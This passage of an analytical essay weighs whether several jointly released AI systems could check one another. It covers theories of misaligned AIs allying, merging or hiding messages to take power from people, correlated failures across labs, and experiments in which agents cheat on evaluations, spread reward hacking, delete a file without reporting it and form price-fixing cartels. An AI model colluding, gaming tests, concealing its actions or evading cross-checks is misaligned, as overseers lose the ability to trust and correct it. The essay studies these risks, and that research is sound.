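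They base their view of defence partly on cybersecurity research. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. There is a 99% chance that the attacker has found one the defender missed. Even if the defender finds and fixes 99 while the attacker finds 50, there is an even chance that the attacker has found the one that is left. The attacker therefore has the advantage when both sides have found few flaws, and the defender gains it only after finding nearly all of them. One of their proposals is to give the defence a head start by having developers find and patch flaws in advance. A joint release could allow time for this if the labs that finished early used their systems to repair other people's software during the months they waited.

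An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. In a fuller version of the model, it weighs its chance of winning against how bad it would be to fail. Suppose Ash's system values sole control at 100, sharing the world at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks if it puts its chance of winning above 60%. If its rivals would punish a failed attack so harshly that it values failure at −140, it attacks only if it puts that chance above about 83%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that more rivals would mean harsher punishment, since more of them could refuse to trade with the loser. They also suggest keeping each AI uncertain about its rivals' capabilities, so that it is less confident of winning.

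That suggestion is hard to reconcile with Goldstein's later paper, which recommends measuring AI capabilities more accurately to prevent war between AIs and people. The later paper uses a bargaining model, in which two sides that agree on who would win can divide what is at stake accordingly and avoid the damage of fighting. Uncertainty is dangerous in this model because it stops them from agreeing on who would win. The polarity model assumes that AIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. If they can, the worry is that they would make a deal at people's expense instead of fighting each other.

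### Whether the systems would side with one another

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which each watches what the others do and matches it. Experiments can show whether current models do either, but the theoretical dispute is about systems much more capable than people.

Eric Drexler thinks good design can prevent collusion even among these systems. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from the 2019 report on AI services, lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that make it harder. Three or four general-purpose systems on public sale would fall short on most of the conditions that make collusion harder.

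| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Three or four jointly released systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Few |
| Effect of a defector | The plot survives | The plot fails | Depends on the task |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Similar products with similar training |
| Communication | Free | A few limited channels | Mostly free, over the internet |
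| Decisions | Repeated and visible to others | Made once and hard to observe | Often repeated |
| Knowledge of all this | Shared | Not shared | Largely shared, through public text |

Adding more systems can make a conspiracy less likely to succeed, because each one might refuse to join or report the plot. If the plot needs every system and each has an independent 80% chance of joining, three systems would all join 51% of the time and ten would all join 11% of the time. If the systems are near-copies that all decide alike, the chance is 80% however many there are.

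Drexler proposes dividing work among AI systems with different roles, rather than selling several all-purpose assistants. Some systems compete to suggest plans, others compete to find faults in them, people choose, and specialised systems carry out the work in small steps. Each part gets only the information it needs, and developers keep the models fixed so that they carry nothing over from one problem to the next. The design applies Madison's method to software by giving the critics an incentive to expose faults in the proposers' plans. Cross-checking deployment could use this design, but a common-date rule that only fixed the launch would not.

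Drexler argues that engineers would choose most of these features anyway, because competing critics improve the answers. That seems right about critics but doubtful about limits on memory and communication. Customers like assistants that remember earlier work and communicate with other software, and both abilities make collusion easier.

Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that playing superintelligent systems off against each other would fail. The hope is that AIs misaligned with people are misaligned with one another too, so each would report the others. Ruthenis describes three ways in which they might cooperate anyway:

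- They could predict one another. As systems get better at reasoning, they reason more alike, until each can work out what the others will decide much as a person could predict an exact copy of themselves. Each would then know that if it joins a conspiracy the others will too, without any message passing between them.
- They could verify one another. Systems able to read each other's code might agree to build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals, and hand their resources to it. People could not join the agreement, because they would not know how to write their own values into the successor or check that someone had done so.
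- They could hide messages in ordinary text or computer code, in patterns too subtle for people to notice.

One reply to the post is that real software doesn't give an AI the opportunity for this. A typical service answers a request and keeps no record of it. The same system might check a hospital patient's treatment plan and, milliseconds later, the strength of a building, with no memory of the patient and no spare computing power to imagine what other AIs would do. These are Drexler's conditions in practice. The reply works well for systems that engineers run this way, but poorly for AI agents that keep notes and work on one task for days.

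Ruthenis thinks these exotic methods are plausible but unnecessary. Powerful groups that hate each other often cooperate against weaker ones, because they can negotiate with each other faster and in more detail than with anyone else. Ruthenis imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe trying to play two colonial powers against each other. The two powers meet constantly but see the tribe only now and then. When the tribe secretly offers one power a deal, that power uses the offer as a bargaining chip with its rival, the rival makes a better offer, and the tribe loses.

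European colonisation is the most common historical comparison in this debate. In 1900 eight powers sent troops to China to put down the Boxer uprising, and within fifteen years most of them were at war with one another. Their rivalry did little to protect China. A reply under Ruthenis's post argues instead that colonial powers mostly raced and fought each other, with local peoples taking sides, and that the choice of ally mattered. By this account the Cherokee did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. But having rivals to choose between helped the Cherokee only while the rivalry lasted. The United States expelled most of them from their homeland in 1838, after France and Britain had stopped competing for it.

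The same critic objects that the AIs are unlikely to all be equally misaligned. Those that partly share human goals could form a coalition with people, and the rest might form an opposing one out of necessity, much as the Allies and the Axis did in the Second World War. This is a stronger case for having several systems, but it depends on some of them being at least partly aligned.

If none of the systems are aligned, two of them can gain by cooperating against people, even if each wants everything for itself and the other is as much of an obstacle as people are. Suppose each values full control at 100 and continued human control at 0. If they remove people from power and then toss a coin for full control, each expects 50, which is better than 0. Having different goals is therefore not enough to prevent cooperation. Their goals would have to be directly opposed, so that each would rather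 get nothing than see the other win. People could give one system a reason not to cooperate by offering it something it values at more than 50, but it would have to believe that they could and would deliver it.

Wei Dai goes further in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, arguing that AIs could merge into a single agent by combining their goals. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept peace with people through the same laws they used among themselves. Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so they would have no reason to maintain any that happened to protect people. Dai adds that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it would be a poor partner for one that doesn't, so the AIs people can trust might be left out of the strongest coalition.

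Today's AIs cannot merge in this way. The ability to coordinate may also develop gradually, so people might see clumsy attempts before successful ones. Goldstein's paper, although it is about bargains between AIs and people, suggests another obstacle. A side whose power is growing quickly cannot credibly promise to honour today's terms once it is stronger. Two AIs improving at different speeds would face the same problem, unless they could verify a common successor and transfer power to it in a single step.

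Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the system doing the checking should have no goals. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities, including the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, but it would take no actions. Because it would have no goals, it would have no reason to accept a bribe from an AI it was checking. The difficulty is building a system without goals that is as capable as the agents it checks.

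### Whom a balance protects

Even a balance of power that works protects only those who are part of it. Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of Poland in 1772, partly so that none of them would gain on the others. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and all three divided the rest in 1795. This was a success by the standards of the theory, even though Poland no longer existed as a state.

A balance of power among AI systems stops any one of them from destroying or dominating the rest. It protects people only if they hold a significant share of that power themselves, or if some of the systems are loyal to them. If the AIs together control far more resources than people do and are willing to cooperate with one another, people gain little protection from the fact that no single AI could win alone.

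People have a good deal of influence today because they own the data centres, run the power stations, make the chips and can legally switch the systems off. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to a small state, which can often influence larger ones by joining a coalition. But a small state needs something to offer, and people's share of the useful work shrinks as AI takes over factories, repairs and security. A joint release doesn't prevent this, and could speed it up if customers trusted the systems more because there were several.

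The other source of protection is loyalty, which is Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main reason for thinking several AIs are safer than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single dominant AI would then be good for people one time in ten. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. But the argument works only for a large population, because with three systems there is a 73% chance that none is aligned. It also depends on an aligned minority being able to protect people from a majority nine times its size, which is plausible only if defence is easy and the majority is divided.

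They accept that people could also die as bystanders in long wars between AIs, even if many of the AIs were on humanity's side. If such wars were common, gambling on a single AI might be safer. They still tentatively favour releasing several AIs, and Wu reaches the same conclusion after considering a worst case in which AIs enslave people and later let them die out.

### Harm without a takeover

A balance among AIs could also fail to protect people even if no AI attacked or conspired. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how this could happen. In its main story, companies buy AI systems that do the work of managers. The companies that automate most grow fastest, and soon they trade mainly with one another, too quickly for people to follow. Critch calls the result a "production web". Each company's board goes along because the company would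 lose to its competitors if it slowed down. Over time the web uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and breathable air.

The race between AI companies does not depend on any of them having bad intentions, and removing one company would not end it, because another would take its place. Parity stops any one company from seizing control, but it makes the problem worse by also stopping any of them from ending the race. A single dominant company could slow down without losing to anyone, whereas a company with three equal rivals would fall behind if it did.

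One objection is that AIs faithful to their owners would warn them. Shareholders do not want to suffocate, and they could ask their AIs to help negotiate limits that bind every company, as governments have done for some kinds of pollution. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on an agreement, which faithful AIs would make easier to reach but would not guarantee. An AI could serve its company perfectly and still advise it, correctly, that slowing down alone would be ruinous.

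The labs could add limits to a joint release, such as requiring a person's approval before any system takes control of farmland or a water supply. These limits would work just as well if the labs released the systems a year apart.

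## How independently the systems would fail

Rival systems can contain a misaligned one only if some of them are aligned. Having four systems instead of one makes it more likely that at least one is aligned. How much more likely depends on whether their failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one lab doesn't make a failure at another more likely.

### The probability argument

Suppose each of *n* systems has a probability *p* of being misaligned, independently of the others. Then:

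chance that all are misaligned = *p*ⁿ

chance that at least one is misaligned = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 10% and four systems, the chance that all four are misaligned is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. As in the earlier comparison of one project with three, which number matters depends on whether good systems can contain a bad one. If a single good system can, the risk with four systems is a thousandth of the risk with one, and if not, it is more than three times as high. The 34% is an objection to having four labs, not specifically to joint release, because it would be the same if the labs released their systems months apart.

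Common-cause failures greatly raise the chance that all four systems fail and slightly lower the chance that at least one does. Reliability engineers often split a component's risk into a part specific to it and a part shared with similar components. Suppose 30% of each system's 10% risk comes from a shared cause. The chance of a shared fault that makes all four misaligned is then 3%, and each system has a separate 7% chance of failing for its own reasons. The chance that all four fail is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.07⁴, or about 3%, three hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.97 × 0.93⁴, or about 27%, compared with about 34% if the failures were independent.

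| Systems | All misaligned (independent) | All misaligned (30% shared) | At least one misaligned (independent) | At least one misaligned (30% shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 27% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.0% | 34% | 27% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 3.0% | 57% | 46% |

With a shared cause, the chance that every system fails never drops below 3%, however many systems there are. The second system removes most of the risk that extra systems can remove, and the third removes nearly all the rest. After that, each new system mainly adds another chance of something going wrong. This is a reason to set a low minimum in any rule that requires a minimum number of systems, though a larger number of good systems might be better able to contain a bad one.

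These inputs are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. But even a small shared cause greatly raises the chance that all four systems fail. If it accounts for only 5% of each system's risk, that chance is about 0.5%, still fifty times what it would be if the systems failed independently.

Studies of real systems usually report a correlation, written *ρ*, which is 0 when failures are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that turns a correlation into the chance that two systems fail together:

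chance that both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two systems each fail 10% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both fail is 1% + 0.3 × 9%, or 3.7%. That is close to the 3.5% in the table for two systems, so a shared cause behind 30% of the risk corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3.

### Programs written separately

Engineers met this problem in ordinary software long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method assumes that programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, and first presented their results in July 1985.

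Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran the versions on a million test inputs. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, much more often than would be expected if they failed independently. On a few of those inputs, eight versions failed. Some students had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

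Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to a later analysis of the data, a developer who can afford several versions is still likely to get better reliability from them than from one.

The students shared no code, but they failed together, largely because the problem was hard in the same places for everyone. Alignment might be similar, so even labs that shared no data, methods or staff could all go wrong where the problem is hardest.

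### How far language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, so two models choosing at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time. The real models agreed 60% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and people would choose it too.

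More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. On the 71-model leaderboard, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company mattered more than accuracy. The most extreme pair from different companies was a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

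In a simulated job market, each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any of 20 employers, compared with the 0.3% expected if employers had ranked applicants independently and at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, but the example shows that when one model misjudges an applicant, applying to other employers that use similar models can give little protection.

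*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity between models with a score that adjusts for their accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them even if they were independent, mostly because both would be right. If they agree on 91%, their similarity score is about 0.5, because 91% is about halfway between 81% and complete agreement. The score also accounts for how confident each model is in each option. Among 130 models, the score rose with capability, even though the comparison covered only models of similar accuracy from different developers.

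Cross-checking deployment would rely on models to judge each other's work, and Goel and colleagues found a bias there as well. They had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model from Alibaba judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model from Meta 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

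More recent papers have measured correlated errors on other kinds of task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging *n* equally good forecasts whose errors have correlation *r* is as accurate as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Three forecasts at 0.77 are therefore equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasts, while three human forecasts are equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.5. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, by the same formula, 30 estimates of unknown quantities from different small models are equivalent to 1.65 independent estimates.

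Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the systems fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that all of them were wrong on 16 of 480 mixed questions and 6 of 200 harder ones, about 3% of each set. If each model independently got a fifth of the questions wrong, all 15 would be wrong about three times in a hundred billion. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted far fewer joint failures than occurred, even with only one model from each company. The sample contained few joint failures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Investors' models of bundled loans had a similar flaw, because they were fitted to ordinary defaults and underestimated the chance of mass default.

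Using models from different companies seems to matter less than someone designing a joint release rule would assume. In the tests in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), when at least one of two copies of the same model failed a task, both failed it 90% of the time. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced this overlap in all six comparisons, but choosing a model from another company did not measurably reduce it further. However, a replacement model was also less capable, so the overlap may have fallen partly because that model failed more often.

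Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when 15 open-weight models from five families judged whether statements were true. When they read the models' judgements from internal activity using one method, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted barely differed, at 9.8% within a family and 8.9% across families. With another method, that share was slightly higher across families. How often each model was wrong mattered at least as much as the correlation, and the share that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% for the best pair to 29% for the worst.

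Combining models still helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently.

None of these studies measured goals. Two models can make the same factual error and have different goals, so a correlation of 0.77 between forecasts is not an estimate of how often misalignment would coincide. It does show that separate companies working in the same way do not automatically produce systems that fail independently.

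### Why separate labs share faults

The most obvious shared cause of failure is data. Every large language model learns from much the same public internet, including the same errors and, increasingly, text that other AI systems wrote. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that companies also evaluate their models on the same tests, so a fault the tests miss can remain in all of them. An attacker can also make several systems fail together, by poisoning data that several labs collect or finding a deceptive input that works on several models.

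Training methods matter more for misalignment, because they shape a model's goals. The leading companies all use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If a model can score well by appearing to succeed, it can learn to fake success, whichever lab trains it. A 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced an influential method of training AI on human preferences, and one of those researchers, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. Staff also move between the companies. Jan Leike and John Schulman, who both led safety or training work at OpenAI, went to Anthropic in 2024. People who move take good safety practices with them, but also their assumptions about which problems are serious.

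Distillation links models more directly, because it trains one model on a stronger model's outputs. It is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In November Reuters cited an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A Chinese system trained partly on Claude's outputs would still disperse power among states, but it might share some of Claude's faults.

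A distilled model may not inherit all of the original model's traits. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave one model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on these lists acquired the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The effect disappeared when the two models had different base models, the versions produced by the first and largest stage of training. A company that distils a competitor's model into its own base model will probably copy faults visible in the outputs, but seems less likely to copy a hidden goal in this way.

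### Where the systems differ

The best evidence of real differences between systems comes from tests of reward hacking, where an AI agent satisfies the scoring through a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. Reward hacking is closer to misalignment than a wrong exam answer is. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report doing so.

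| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its place relative to Neon is uncertain. The gap between Astra and Grok is far too large to be due to chance. However, Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a regulator can learn little about how a model will behave from knowing which company made it. The ranking also depends on which fault is tested. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions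 in material an agent reads.

Different failure rates don't prove that failures are independent. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats in 4.1% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. If the two are independent, both cheat on the same task about 0.3% of the time. If Neon cheats on every task where Opus does, the figure is 4.1%. The averages fit either case, but they limit how often both systems can fail, because two systems cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. Astra and Grok could therefore cheat together in at most 0.8% of runs, even if Grok cheats on every task where Astra does. For a cross-checking deployment, one very reliable checker may be more useful than several different ones.

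Other tests suggest that almost all models tend to cheat, though how often and how they do it vary. Kouremetis's *Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested 22 frontier models on hacking exercises, and all but one cheated. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked computers outside the exercise or probed the testing software.

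AISI found no sign that more capable models cheated more often, and concluded that the details of training strongly shape this behaviour. This is encouraging for joint release because models' factual mistakes seem to become more similar as the models improve, but their cheating need not. The differences in cheating may come partly from the tests, however. Anthropic warns that a model with a low failure rate in its audits may not have been given the version of the test most likely to make it fail. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

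### What "independently developed" would have to mean

A minimum-number rule needs a definition of independence that a regulator can apply to two particular systems. Separate ownership is easy to check, and it helps to disperse power among companies, but it says little about shared faults. A stricter definition could require four things:

- **Separate base models.** Neither system may start from the other's weights or from a base model that both labs used.
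- **No distillation.** Neither lab may deliberately train on the other system's outputs, or on those of a third model that both labs used. Labs would have to keep records of their training data, and the rule would have to tolerate some AI-written text from the public internet.
- **Separate safety work.** Different teams must design the training that shapes each system's behaviour and the tests that look for faults, so that one team's blind spot does not affect both systems.
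- **Limited overlap in failures.** The systems must not fail together too often when an outside tester gives them the same tasks.

The third requirement has a serious drawback, because labs make their systems safer by sharing methods. Suppose four labs each face a 10% risk, 30% of it from shared causes. They then pool their safety research, which halves each lab's risk to 5% but raises the proportion from shared causes to 60%. The chance that all four fail is still about 3%, while the chance that at least one fails drops from 27% to about 11%. In this example, forbidding the labs to share would make people less safe. A regulator might do better to let labs share their safety methods and insist only that they don't rely on one another's tests.

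To measure the overlap, testers would have to give every system the same private tasks and record each failure, since overall scores hide which failures coincide. They could then calculate what share of the better system's errors the other one exposes by disagreeing:

share exposed = 1 − (chance that both fail) / (failure rate of the better system)

Suppose Ash's system fails on 5% of tasks and Birch's on 10%. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.5% of tasks, and Birch's system exposes 90% of the errors in Ash's. If Birch's system also fails on every task that Ash's does, it exposes none. A rule could require one system to expose, say, 70% of another's errors, and more on tasks where a mistake would do more damage.

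Testers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. A model that accepts both contradicts itself, and two models that both do so on the same pair must share an error. In one of their examples, two models jointly accept the false statement in 10 pairs out of 100, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The method finds those 6 but misses the other 4, in which both models confidently reject the true statement. It also finds almost nothing when developers have trained the models to be consistent.

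Counting joint failures can also make systems look more independent than they are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that many of the AI-written programs that failed different tests contained the same underlying fault. Testers therefore need to find out why each system failed, which takes much more work than scoring it.

Rare failures are even harder to test for. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argued that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence when software has to be extremely reliable. To be 95% confident that two systems fail together less than once in 10,000 tasks, a regulator would need about 30,000 tasks with no joint failures. That might be feasible for AI, which can do many tasks in a day. But the tasks would test behaviour,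 while a system's goals come from a training process that its developer carries out only once, so running Ash's finished system 30,000 times does not give 30,000 chances to see whether Ash's training methods produce the same hidden goal as Birch's.

If a misaligned system behaves well in every test, testers have no failures to compare with those of other systems. They could partly get around this by training copies of one lab's system to have a known hidden goal and measuring how often the other labs' systems detect it. This would show how well those systems catch that kind of fault, though a real fault might be different.

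A regulator would also have to repeat the measurements after release, because systems that see one another's work can learn one another's faults. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. If Birch's system were used to check the work of Ash's system, it would have to read that work and could learn to cheat from it.

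## What experiments and incidents show about collusion between AI systems

Systems from several developers can check one another only if they don't cooperate against the people who rely on the checks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail: miscoordination, where systems with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where systems with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where systems cooperate although people want them to compete. Whether cooperation does harm depends on the setting. Sharing information is part of the job when two systems are repairing a power grid, but it is collusion when they are bidding against each other for the repair contract.

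Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that can lead to these failures: private information, how agents are connected, selection pressures in training, unstable feedback, difficulty in making credible promises, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and weak security. They warn about collusion in safety schemes that set AI systems against one another. Cross-checking deployment is one such scheme.

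The best test for a joint release would involve frontier systems from different developers, with real consequences for people. The existing evidence does not meet all of these conditions. Simulations have put rival labs' frontier models into the same market, but with play money. The best-documented real incident involved only one company's models, and the field evidence on prices comes from much simpler software.

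### Rival models running vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Each model manages a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, and the one with the most money at the end wins. The models can email one another, trade and transfer money.

In July 2026 the competitors were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report.

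Suppose the three machines sell 300 bottles a day in total and split the sales equally when their prices match. At a price of $2.15, each machine makes 65 cents a bottle, or $65 a day. If Sol cuts its price by one cent and gets 200 of the 300 sales, it makes 64 cents a bottle, or $128 a day. Human cartels often break down because their members have the same incentive to undercut each other. Sol finished the year with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

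Models from three competing developers easily agreed to fix prices, but one of them, Sol, soon broke the agreement by undercutting the others. This is only partly reassuring, because undercutting was profitable for Sol, and a system motivated by profit might keep a bad agreement if that were more profitable.

Other rounds suggest that the tendency to collude varies widely, even among one company's models. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier Claude models. Claude Fable 5 later competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and only Fable 5 started price collusion, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in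 9 of 12 runs.

The simulation encourages ruthless play. When Andon Labs tested Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a digest of Anthropic's report on the model. The models also recognized that they were in a simulation, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, and they might act differently with real customers. A contest among three rivals can't show whether three copies of Sol would have kept to the price floor for longer. That would require running the same market with a mixture of models and again with copies of one model.

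### Markets with one model and with several

Sellers can also collude tacitly, each keeping its price high because it expects a cut to start a price war. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple software can learn to do this. They had copies of a trial-and-error learning algorithm set prices in a simulated market where the copies couldn't communicate. The copies settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other cut too for a while, then both returned to the high price. Other economists have argued that such algorithms may look collusive only because they haven't tried enough low prices.

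Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer repeated the experiment with language models. They put copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market and told them to maximise long-run profit. The copies quickly reached prices above the competitive level and mentioned a fear of price wars in their written plans. Seemingly harmless changes to the instructions' wording affected how high the prices went.

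The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied places where two stations compete and found that profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. In an early version of the study, they estimated the increase at 28%. They inferred which stations used the software from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so they could not tell whether neighbours with the same vendor colluded more than neighbours with different ones.

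Lee (2026) made that comparison with language models in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. In each market, four sellers set prices for 200 rounds. Each seller was run by a cheap model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The models could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination. Lee tested markets where one model ran all four sellers, where two models ran two sellers each, and where all four models ran one each, and repeated each combination 20 times.

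Each unit cost a seller 1.00. In a competitive market the price would be about 1.33 and each seller would make a profit of about 0.08 a round. If the four acted as a monopoly, they would charge about 2.05 and make about 0.20 each. But a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would make 0.34 and leave them with 0.08 each. Lee measured collusion as the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers actually made:

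collusion score = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If each seller made 0.14, for example, the score would be 0.06/0.12, or 50%.

| Models in the market | Average collusion score | Runs near monopoly profit (of 20) | Runs in which prices settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 17 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 16 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 5 | 14 |
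| GPT only | −15% | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 19 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 6 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 5 | 16 |
| All four | 2% | 3 | 5 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 6 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4 | 2 |

Mixed markets had an average score of 31% and same-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were combined mattered much more. Gemini and Claude, which come from competing companies, together produced the most collusive market, but none of the differences for individual pairs holds up after a correction for the number of comparisons. Lee's firmest result about mixing is that the market with all four models was much less collusive than the average same-model market. Half of the four-model runs ended near the competitive level.

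Differences in how the models set prices explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Markets with Gemini started higher and tended to stop higher. The GPT model never stopped adjusting its price, and two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling. Despite the GPT model's low scores, prices were high in the GPT-only markets. They averaged 2.62, which is above the monopoly price and so high that the sellers lost customers.

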